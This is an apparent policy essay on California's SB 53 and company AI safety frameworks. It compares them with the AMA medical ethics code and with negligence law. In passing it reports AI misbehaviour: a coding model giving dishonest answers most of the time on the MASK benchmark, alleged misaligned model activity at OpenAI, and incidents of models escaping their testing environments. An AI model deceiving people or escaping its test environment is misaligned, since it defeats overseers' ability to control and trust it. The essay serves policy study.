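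Scores also varied widely between commitments. Watermarking averaged 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent. The security of model weights averaged only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (One passage in the study gives 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the individual company scores.)

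A zero in the White House study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. A point can also overstate a company's performance. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the study has no measurements from before the companies signed, it cannot show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

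SaferAI's scores have a different weakness, because they measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch any dangerous model and still score well for having a threshold. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and disclosed this in the assessment.

Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 34 per cent applies to version 2.2, which still contained the pause. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose winter edition appeared in December 2025, rates companies on a range of safety practices, not just their frameworks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more recent, and Gallagher cites its finding that it remains uncertain how well frameworks work and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

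### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project has accused several developers of breaking their own rules. In one case, which predates SB 53, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

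In its February 2026 SB 53 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the group disputed OpenAI's claim that a "High" cybersecurity rating required certain safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy. Gallagher points to an inconsistency in the model's safety report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but accepted on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both rejected OpenAI's description of the framework as ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release, and no public finding or penalty had followed by mid-November.

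If the Midas Project is right, the pressure Karnofsky described can affect how a company interprets its framework as well as how it tests its models. OpenAI accepted the high rating and then narrowly interpreted what that rating required.

Google's case, from the same month, depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run further tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.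 If Google ran the further tests, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate. But if the model was new, SB 53 probably required a public report when users first got access to it.

The California Attorney General has since made a broader accusation. In the introduction to his November 2026 complaint, he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which he does not name there, and that it misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. He uses the alleged breaches as evidence of deception. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. If that is true, it shows how hard it can be to prove a breach when the company holds the records. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned model activity.

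Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and no reliable method of controlling their systems. It does not accuse any of them of breaking a framework. A developer could not defeat the claim merely by proving it had kept every promise in its framework.

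## Why might a legislature rely on company frameworks anyway?

California deliberately let developers write their own frameworks. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier, stricter bill and asked three senior academics to help the state find a workable approach. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would draw on developers' expertise but have someone independent check their claims. It took no position on any bill, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as putting this principle into practice.

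### Developers know the most about their models

To set a safety threshold for a new model, a regulator would need to know what the model can do, how reliably tests detect it, and which safeguards work. Bommasani and colleagues write that the leading laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". They cite OpenAI's report in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. An agency writing its own rules that spring would have had to start from the companies' results. A law that requires companies to write their own safety plans uses their knowledge even if the state does not have it.

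The same working group explained why this advantage is dangerous. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have similar motives, and they note that many have called for transparency. But they conclude that regulation suffers when a company knows much more about a risk than its regulator does.

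So the best reason for relying on developers is also a reason to doubt that anyone can check them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy, and outsiders had even less information. The working group recommended independent verification to address this problem, but SB 53 includes little of it and relies more on trusting developers. The advocacy group ARI wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, as the working group had advised.

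### Detailed rules go out of date

Legislators also face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, their rules may prove useless, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. Requiring frameworks seems to address this dilemma, because developers have to take some precautions now and can change them as they learn. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as setting requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices". Anthropic similarly wants a minimum set of "flexible, lightweight requirements" that do not lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense.

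SB 53's threshold for which models it covers, 10²⁶ computing operations, shows how quickly a technical rule in a statute can become outdated. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, AI algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, by early 2027 a developer could use half the computing power to match a model that was just above the threshold when Newsom signed the act, and the act would not cover the new model. A statutory list of tests and pass marks would probably have become outdated at least as fast.

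This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against an outside standard. New York's original ban on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" named no test, so new technology would not have made it obsolete. Detailed rules can also change. Bommasani and colleagues call California's building standards "extremely prescriptive" (a stair may be at most 7.5 inches high), yet the state keeps updating them and construction continues. They add that getting the code right took a lot of trial and error, which would be an unacceptable way to learn about catastrophes. Still, an agency could revise a safety requirement as evidence came in, and Anthropic itself has said that regulators should have this power. So a rule can be flexible even if the regulated company doesn't write it.

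Anthropic wants requirements to adapt "as consensus best practices emerge", but does not specify whose consensus would count. If only developers' agreement counts, the arrangement is circular, as described earlier. Including independent researchers and public agencies would make the law's standards partly independent of the companies it regulates.

### Frameworks as evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 also value what the state may learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues on implementing the act, presents it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. If several developers published different thresholds for the same danger, along with their test results, a legislature could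 see which thresholds were practical, which tests had missed something, and which promises only one company had been willing to make. It could then write a firmer rule than it could have at the start.

Legislators had a lot to learn about how AI companies handle risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index that gave major AI developers an average of 47 per cent for disclosing risks and 31 per cent for disclosing what they did about them. Published frameworks have already allowed some comparisons between companies, including SaferAI's scores for 12 of them.

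But a legislature can learn much more from comparable disclosures. A California Assembly committee's analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". If one developer tests how much its model helps with pathogens using multiple-choice questions and another uses laboratory trials with novices, their results will not show whose model is more dangerous. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that the law should require more detail about tests and mitigations.

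The act's incident reports also have a gap. The emergency office did not count the Hugging Face attack as reportable, though it was probably the most informative incident of the act's first year. *Trust but Verify* therefore recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Some people worry about the opposite problem, that companies will report a great deal and nobody will learn from it. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that prefers SB 53 to stricter rules, points out that large developers must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It warns that the filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the emergency office analyses them and shares what it learns. The office will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether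 the warning is right.

A New York City disclosure law of this kind requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and few published anything, so outsiders could not tell who was exempt and who was breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues use this experience to warn against letting companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them. SB 53's revenue threshold is easier to check, but a developer still makes the first decision about whether an updated model is new enough to need a report, as Google did with Deep Think.

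### Enforced self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement, which they called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, and the state would punish it for breaking them. Their reasons were much like those given for SB 53: a company knows its own operations, can tailor rules to them, and can change the rules faster than a government can. But they expected companies to try to write rules that evaded the spirit of the law, so their model gives the regulator a say before the rules take effect.

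| Ayres and Braithwaite's model | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The company writes rules for its own circumstances | The developer writes a framework |
| A regulator approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak | No agency approves or rejects frameworks |
| Outside groups can comment before approval | Outsiders have no formal chance to comment |
| An independent compliance group inside the company looks for breaches | The developer describes its internal governance and must have a channel for employees to report concerns |
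| The regulator checks the compliance group's work | No agency makes routine checks |
| The state can punish a breach of the company's own rules | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 includes the first and last of these steps but omits most of the steps in between. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a regulator would have rejected the made-up developer's framework, which promised only "appropriate" mitigations, and asked for specific safeguards before any model was released.

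If the law required approval, a regulator without enough expertise might approve weak frameworks, and a company could then cite the approval in its defence after an accident. California would have to recruit from a small field. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the state's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. They moved after doing the work, so this is not evidence of bias, but it does suggest how hard a regulator would have to compete for staff. It was reasonable for California not to require approval in 2025, when no state agency was ready to give it. But without approval, the state can't rely on Ayres and Braithwaite's argument, which depends on it as a safeguard against self-serving rules.

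The EU comes closer to their model because the AI Office sees signatories' full frameworks and can challenge the safeguards in them, though it does not approve frameworks in advance.

### Management-based regulation

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied a broader category in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). This kind of regulation requires a factory, for example, to study its own hazards and write a plan for reducing them, but leaves most of the plan's content to the factory. Other kinds of regulation require a particular filter or limit the pollution that leaves the chimney.

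Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach is most useful when firms differ so much that no single technology suits them all, and when the government cannot easily measure the result. Advanced AI meets the second condition, since nobody can measure how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. It only partly meets the first, because SB 53 covers a few large developers that build broadly similar models, although their methods change quickly.

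The regulator still has to tell a serious plan from an empty one, especially when a firm's interests conflict with the public's. If it cannot measure results, it has to judge the plan itself, which requires expertise and access to the firm's records. The difficulty of measuring results therefore makes management-based regulation both attractive for AI and hard to enforce. SB 53 gives no agency the job of judging plans.

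Some evidence suggests that planning duties work. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied 14 American states that had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals, most of them around 1990. The laws generally required manufacturing plants to examine how they used these chemicals and to plan reductions. Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in their releases with changes at plants in states without such laws. Releases fell roughly 30 per cent more at the plants that had to plan. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded, perhaps because the plants had made the cheapest improvements first.

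This is a large effect for a law that does not tell a plant how much to reduce. But the plants reported their own releases, and they could stop reporting a chemical once their use of it fell below the federal threshold, so some of the apparent reduction may not have been real.

The comparison with AI also has two weaknesses. Plants had to report their releases in pounds under a separate federal law, so regulators and neighbours could see whether planning had made a difference. No similar measure exists for catastrophic AI risk. A plant may also save money by using less of an expensive chemical, whereas a developer that delays a model for more testing usually loses money.

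Several of the state laws required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. A plant manager in Massachusetts could put an ambitious idea in the plan without risking a penalty if the company later dropped it. SB 53, by contrast, penalises companies that don't follow their own frameworks. Bennear's result therefore supports requiring companies to think about their risks, but it is weaker evidence on whether to fine them for departing from what they wrote.

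Planning can also become a formality. For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair interviewed people at large Australian mining companies. Head offices had introduced elaborate safety systems, but at some mines, where people distrusted senior management, staff complied only superficially. An inspector who read only the paperwork could have missed this.

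### Will the first step be the last?

The case for relying on frameworks is much stronger if the arrangement is temporary. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says American AI law should not end there. But the act has no expiry date and sets no deadline for replacing company frameworks with firmer rules.

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show how hard it can be to reverse first choices. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to fix.

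Laws can become entrenched in a similar way. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model, and Anthropic wants Congress to extend such practices nationwide. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If a similar federal law also barred states from going further, California could not take its second step. The working group had described this happening with tobacco, where weaker federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. ARI quoted Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" and opposed using it as a federal standard.

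So far, though, California has not treated the act as final. In November 2026, less than 14 months after Newsom signed it, his office published recommendations that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In October, Anthropic also asked the state to require independent assessment of developers' safety claims, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

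This is evidence against the fear that California would stop at frameworks, but weaker evidence that the state learned from frameworks what to do next. When the Governor of California announced the recommendations, he pointed to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and to companies' efforts to automate AI research, but he did not credit developers' frameworks with revealing either problem. The recommendations may also change before they become law. New York's legislature passed an independent standard in 2025, but the final amended act did not include it.

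## Do medical ethics codes stay independent once the law adopts them?

In medicine, too, the law and a private text refer to each other. Each American state licenses doctors through a medical board, which can suspend or revoke a licence for unprofessional conduct. Several boards use the Code of Medical Ethics to help decide what counts as unprofessional. The American Medical Association (AMA), a private membership association with no power over licences, writes the code, and one of the code's principles requires physicians to "respect the law". This looks like the loop between SB 53 and the developers' frameworks, but much of the code's content comes from neither the law nor what most doctors do.

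### How states adopt the code

A 2015 regulation, printed in the South Dakota Legislature's *Ethics*, copies the nine principles of the AMA's code word for word into the state's rules and requires every licensed physician to follow them. Breaking one is unprofessional conduct. The AMA's more detailed opinions have a lower status, because the board "may utilize" those in the 2012–2013 edition as guidance.

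Alaska uses a static reference. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Ethical standards* adopts the 2016 edition of the AMA's code as the ethical standards for physicians, and the codes of three other associations for osteopaths, podiatrists and physician assistants.

Maine's reference is dynamic but looser. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Medical Ethics* (2001) calls the "most recent edition" of the AMA's opinions "one of the primary sources" for defining ethical behaviour. The AMA can therefore change what the board consults, but the board may also consult other sources.

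Some states that adopt the code make an exception for their own laws. A national survey by Ty Alper, a death-penalty lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes a Tennessee regulation that adopts the whole code "to the extent it does not conflict with state law" (*The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, 2009). Maryland's medical board could consider the AMA's principles but did not have to follow them.

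The AMA introduces its principles by stating that they "are not laws, but standards of conduct". South Dakota made the principles law but left out that introduction. The odd result is that a state regulation now requires doctors to respect the law and also to recognise a responsibility to seek changes in it.

### Who writes and interprets it

The AMA wrote its first code in 1847, the year it was founded. Its Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs now drafts opinions that apply the code's principles to particular subjects, and its policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, approves them. The House last revised the principles themselves in 2001.

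Interpretation is split among more bodies. The council interprets the code for the profession, but the worst penalty a medical society can impose is loss of membership. The AMA generally lacks the legal authority or the resources to investigate unethical doctors, so it directs people with complaints to the state boards. Each board decides for itself what the code means for a doctor's licence.

Courts also use the code, even where no statute mentions it. Geraghty (2001), in *The Code as Expert Witness*, counted 225 legal citations of it since 1943, including 181 between 1980 and 1999. In *Tarasoff*, for example, California's Supreme Court cited the code when it noted that a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect someone from harm. Geraghty published the count in the AMA's own ethics journal, and a citation does not prove that the code changed the result. Still, the title's comparison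 is a good one because the code, like an expert witness, can persuade a court without binding it.

### Where the code gets its content

Tracing a term until it reaches something definite works better for medical ethics codes than it did for OpenAI's "acceptable risk levels". The central duty is to the patient, whose welfare the AMA (2016) asks physicians to place above their own "self-interest or obligations to others", which would include obligations to an employer. A doctor who wants to leave a case must notify the patient in time to find another doctor. A doctor should also resist a request to discharge a patient who is likely to be unsafe at home. None of these duties depends on a statute for its meaning.

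The principle that requires physicians to respect the law also requires them to recognise a responsibility to seek changes in legal requirements that are "contrary to the best interests of the patient". Doctors must therefore judge the law by the patient's interests, which the law does not define for them.

The AMA's *Preface & Preamble* addresses conflicts between medical ethics and the law. It states that "ethical responsibilities usually exceed legal duties", and that a doctor acquitted in court has not necessarily acted ethically. It adds that the law sometimes "mandates conduct that is ethically unacceptable". The AMA says doctors who consider a law unjust should work to change it, and that "in exceptional circumstances of unjust laws, ethical responsibilities should supersede legal duties". It does not explain which circumstances are exceptional, and it cannot protect a doctor who acts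 on this advice from the legal consequences.

The code is much less independent on technical questions. Its first principle requires "competent medical care" but does not define competence, and the AMA states that its opinions on the patient–physician relationship are not meant to set standards of clinical practice. Surgeons learn how many checks to make before an operation from research and from what other surgeons do, and courts have had to decide how far to trust professional custom on such points. The code mainly establishes whose interests a doctor serves. SB 53 has no rule for how safe a model must be, and that question is closer to the technical ones the AMA leaves open.

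### Doctors at executions

Lethal injection tests the code's independence more than most subjects do, because many state laws call for conduct that the AMA forbids. Under the AMA's *Capital Punishment*, each doctor's view of the death penalty is a matter of conscience, but a physician "must not participate in a legally authorized execution". Participation includes choosing injection sites, starting intravenous lines, monitoring vital signs and attending as a physician. A doctor may relieve a prisoner's acute suffering before the execution, and may certify the death after someone else has declared it.

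States have practical reasons to want doctors present at executions. When Alper wrote, nearly all of them used three drugs: an anaesthetic, a paralysing agent and a drug that stops the heart. If the anaesthetic failed, the paralysed prisoner could suffer severely without being able to show it. Staff who could not find a usable vein generally needed a doctor to insert a central line, a tube into a large, deep vein.

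Prisoners' lawyers argued that lethal injection was constitutional only with skilled medical staff. Lawyers for the states replied that medical ethics prohibited doctors from taking part. The states were using a private code to resist a stricter legal requirement, even though doctors were taking part. Doctors had attended all eleven of California's lethal injections, and in Georgia a doctor had inserted a central line when nurses failed to find a vein.

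Alper searched the statutes and regulations governing medical boards in all 50 states for references to the AMA's ethical standards. Only seven of the 35 states that then had the death penalty explicitly incorporated the standards. Ohio and Kentucky did so by statute, and Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Tennessee by regulation. Five of the 15 states without the death penalty also explicitly incorporated them. Alper reported that no medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection.

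The count includes only formal adoption, so it understates the code's influence. Alper listed Maine among the states without a reference to it, although the state's board had called the code a primary source since 2001. South Dakota's rule came six years after the study.

In most death-penalty states, a board that wanted to punish a doctor for taking part in an execution would have had to use a general clause, typically one covering departures from "acceptable and prevailing practice" or from the profession's ethics. Alper thought such a clause was highly unlikely to cover executions, because the prevailing practice at executions was for doctors to take part. If a court agreed, the clause would be circular in the same way as the EU Code's definition of "best practice". Under the AMA's opinion, by contrast, taking part can be unethical however many doctors do it.

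### The North Carolina case

The North Carolina Medical Board did try to enforce the AMA's view. Its *Capital Punishment* (2007) adopted the AMA's opinion except where it was "inconsistent with North Carolina state law". A 1909 statute required a prison physician to be present at every execution, so the board promised not to punish a doctor merely for being there. But it warned that "any verbal or physical activity" that went beyond the statute and facilitated the execution could lead to discipline.

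The warning led to three executions being halted within three weeks, according to *Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007). In February the state approved a new protocol that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's "essential body functions", which the board had just prohibited doctors from doing. The Department of Correction sued the board on 6 March. That day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March as ordered, because no physician would risk discipline. The court cancelled the execution.

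The trial judge ruled for the department that September, finding that the 1909 statute overrode the board's policy (amednews, 2007). The state's Supreme Court affirmed the decision 4–3 in May 2009. Justice Edward Thomas Brady wrote for the majority that it was "simply illogical" to read the statute as requiring a physician who would only "occupy space in a nonprofessional capacity" (amednews, *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions*, 2009). The court also reasoned that, because the legislature had written the death penalty law and created the board, letting the board punish participation would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly".

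Justice Robin Hudson dissented. The Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* quotes her view that the policy was "a valid exercise" of the board's statutory authority, and that only the legislature should reduce that authority. Both sides were arguing about who had the power to punish doctors, so neither needed to decide whether the AMA was right about executions. The board had already conceded that the legislature came first by including an exception for state law in its policy.

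Alper counts decisions in California and Georgia as support for the same conclusion. A California appeals court reasoned in 1998 that the legislature could not have both provided for doctors at executions and exposed them to discipline for attending. The Georgia case is weaker evidence because the medical board there did not want to act. A group of doctors tried to force it to investigate and lost. The trial judge asked their lawyer why an AMA ethical opinion should become Georgia law when, by his guess, fewer than half of the state's physicians belonged to the AMA.

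Legislatures have gone further than the courts. After a 1994 complaint over the execution of John Wayne Gacy, Illinois passed a law to stop its medical board from disciplining doctors who take part in executions. By 2009 at least eight states had declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, which removes it from a medical board's jurisdiction. North Carolina did the same in 2013. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Practice of Medicine* excludes "any assistance whatsoever rendered with an execution" from the definition of practicing medicine. That wording may also prevent the board from acting on a complaint that a doctor assisted incompetently.

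### What survived

The AMA kept its position, and its president at the time, Nancy Nielsen, said its policies on executions "remain unaffected by this ruling". Its wording on physicians taking part has since become firmer, changing from "should not" in the opinion that North Carolina's board quoted in 2007 to "must not" in the current one. The AMA uses "must" only for duties that leave physicians no discretion. The change may have come from a general revision of the code rather than from the case.

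Some private penalties also survived. In February 2010, nine months after the ruling, the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, made the AMA's opinion part of its standards. The board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) warns that it may revoke the certificate of anyone who takes part in a lethal injection, and that doctors should not have to violate medical ethics "even if these acts are legal". An anaesthesiologist can practise lawfully without a certificate, but many hospitals expect one. The AMA's own penalty is weaker because only about a fifth of American doctors were members in 2009.

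On 21 May 2026, a team spent more than an hour trying to insert a second intravenous line into Tony Carruthers, a prisoner on Tennessee's death row. A doctor working for the prison system then tried and failed to place a central line, and the governor called off the execution. KFF Health News' *After Failed Execution, Health Workers Say State’s Rules Flout Medical Ethics* reports that more than 40 doctors and nurses wrote to the governor, asking him to pause executions and remove health workers from the procedure. They argued that Tennessee's rules conflicted with medical ethics and the AMA's guidelines.

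The prisoner's sister filed a complaint with the state's health department, according to AP's *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026). She alleged that the doctor breached medical ethics by taking part at all, and that he was unqualified because he had not placed a central line in over a decade. A retired anaesthesiologist told AP that such a gap does not necessarily disqualify a doctor. The doctor told NPR in September that "the doctor does not participate in the execution" and only declares the person dead. The AMA's definition of participation includes trying to start a line for the injection.

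The department keeps complaints confidential unless it files formal charges, so the outcome is unknown. If Tennessee still adopts the code only where state law does not conflict with it, the allegation of taking part will probably fail for the reason that prevailed in North Carolina. The allegation about competence may have a better chance. Meanwhile, the state chose the same doctor for Christa Pike's execution on 30 September, which also failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Christa Pike's Lawyers Questioned Execution Doctor's Qualifications Weeks Before Botched Tennessee Procedure*.

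The code gave doctors a reason to refuse and critics a rule to cite, but it did not stop a state from using a doctor in executions if it could find one who was willing. Some physicians also think the rule is wrong. David Waisel, an anaesthesiologist in Boston, argued that excluding the people most able to prevent suffering makes a botched execution more likely. Alper largely agreed, and concluded that medical boards had good reason not to intervene even where they had the power to.

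### When the code protected doctors

The AMA's antitrust record is the main evidence against using medicine as a model. For much of the twentieth century, the association's ethics rules stopped doctors from advertising or soliciting patients, and discouraged some contracts that paid doctors a salary or a fixed fee. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1979 that these rules unlawfully restrained competition. A federal appeals court upheld most of the commission's order in 1980, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1982 by a tied vote.

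The AMA could defend a ban on advertising as protection against quacks and false claims, and the Commission still allowed it to act against deceptive advertisements. But the ban also covered truthful advertisements, so patients found it harder to compare prices, and established doctors, who had helped to write the rule, faced less competition.

The other case concerned chiropractors. One of the AMA's ethical principles barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose methods had no scientific basis. From the 1960s the AMA applied it to all chiropractors, so a doctor who referred a patient to one was violating the principle. Chester Wilk and several other chiropractors sued in 1976. In 1987 a federal judge, Susan Getzendanner, found that the AMA had organised an illegal boycott, and an appeals court affirmed her decision in 1990.

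Getzendanner saw signs that the AMA had an economic motive but accepted that its main motive was care for patients. The AMA lost because it had not shown that its view of chiropractic was reasonable throughout the boycott, or that a less restrictive measure, such as educating the public, would have failed.

This case is in some ways more worrying than the advertising case, because doctors sincerely believed in a rule that also suppressed their competitors, and the AMA had little reason to examine it. The pressure to change came from antitrust law, a standard the AMA had not written. A state that had adopted the AMA's full code in 1970 would have adopted both restrictions along with the duties to patients.

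The chiropractors' case also matters for any code that AI developers share. If competing companies agreed not to release certain models, or not to deal with a developer that lacked certain safeguards, a court might ask them the questions that the AMA could not answer. A sincere concern for safety would help them but might not be enough.

### What AI developers lack

AI companies have adopted one feature of a profession, the written code, without most of the institutions that support it.

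A doctor's ethics code creates a duty to someone other than the employer. If a hospital wants to discharge a patient who is not ready to leave, the doctor can cite a published obligation to resist. An AI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe has no equivalent obligation to cite. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not oblige anyone to report a danger or to refuse to work on a release. AI researchers also have no counterpart to the patient. A duty to the customer would miss most of the danger, because a pathogen made with a model's help could harm people who have never used the model. Engineering is a closer precedent, because the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to hold public safety paramount.

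A medical licence belongs to an individual. North Carolina's board collects each doctor's disciplinary record, malpractice judgments and settlements of $75,000 or more, and publishes most of this information. A doctor who loses a licence cannot resume the same work at another hospital in the state. By contrast, SB 53 fines only the company, so a manager who approved an inadequate test could move to a competitor the next month without any public record of the approval.

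However, individual licences would fit AI development imperfectly. A surgeon's mistake can usually be traced to the surgeon, but hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and a failure may result from several reasonable decisions by different teams. A licence would make more sense for the few people who approve a model's release. The people responsible for systemic risk under the EU's Code of Practice do not hold a licence that could be revoked.

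Medical discipline depends heavily on peers. Health professionals hold ten of the 13 seats on North Carolina's medical board, and the law requires them to declare that they are willing to discipline their peers. They can recognise bad practice that a lay official might miss. They may also be lenient, and Alper described medical boards' attitude to executions as "decidedly hands-off". At AI companies, the nearest equivalent is an internal safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Its members have the expertise, but they work for the company whose release they are reviewing.

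Doctors also go through a common training, medical school and then a residency, before most of them take a permanent job, so they usually learn the profession's norms from people other than their eventual employer. AI researchers come from computer science, physics, mathematics and other fields, some without a degree, and many first learn how to evaluate a dangerous capability from their employer. That makes it easier for the company to change their idea of what is normal. Common training can also spread errors, and it may have contributed to doctors' shared view of chiropractors.

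A hospital chain losing money to a competitor may pressure its doctors, but no hospital can rewrite the AMA's code to remove their duty to patients. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its commitment to pause without anyone else's agreement. The AMA could weaken its code too, but only with the agreement of delegates from across the profession. Even then, the older text would remain in force in Alaska until the state amended its regulation.

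The Frontier Model Forum could draft a common code for AI developers, but its members are the developers the code would cover. Doctors also vote on rules that bind them, as the advertising ban showed. But they work for thousands of hospitals and practices, so no small group of employers controls the vote.

A legislature could create some of these institutions for AI, for example by licensing the people who approve releases, but it would still need a source for the technical standard. The AMA's code never supplied one for medicine. In malpractice cases, judges and juries have had to decide whether a treatment was careful enough, usually by hearing what other doctors would have done.

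## Can a court find a whole industry's practice inadequate?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An injured person who sues (the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury that the law compensates.

"Reasonable" has no fixed meaning, and courts decide what it requires in two main ways. One is to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947: a person is careless to skip a precaution if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. The other is to ask what people in the defendant's line of work ordinarily do. Custom is useful evidence because it shows which precautions are practical, and a company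 that skipped a step its competitors all take would have to explain why. Custom is less useful as evidence when the whole industry skips the step.

### The tugs without radios

Hand dealt with that problem fifteen years before he wrote his formula. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank after the tugs rescued its crew.

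Four other tugs on the same route had put in at the breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified that radio reports had helped persuade them to stop. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the masters personally and did not work properly.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (Southern District of New York, 1931), the trial judge relied on custom to conclude that the owner had a duty to supply working radios. He accepted one master's testimony that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and called the practice almost universal.

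On appeal, in the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), Hand read the same evidence differently. He saw no general custom among owners of providing radios, since only one company supplied them to its tugs and the rest left the matter to their crews. He still found the owner liable. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". A radio cost little and worked fairly reliably if maintained. A tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre in a storm, and its crew needed a radio to learn of one so far ahead.

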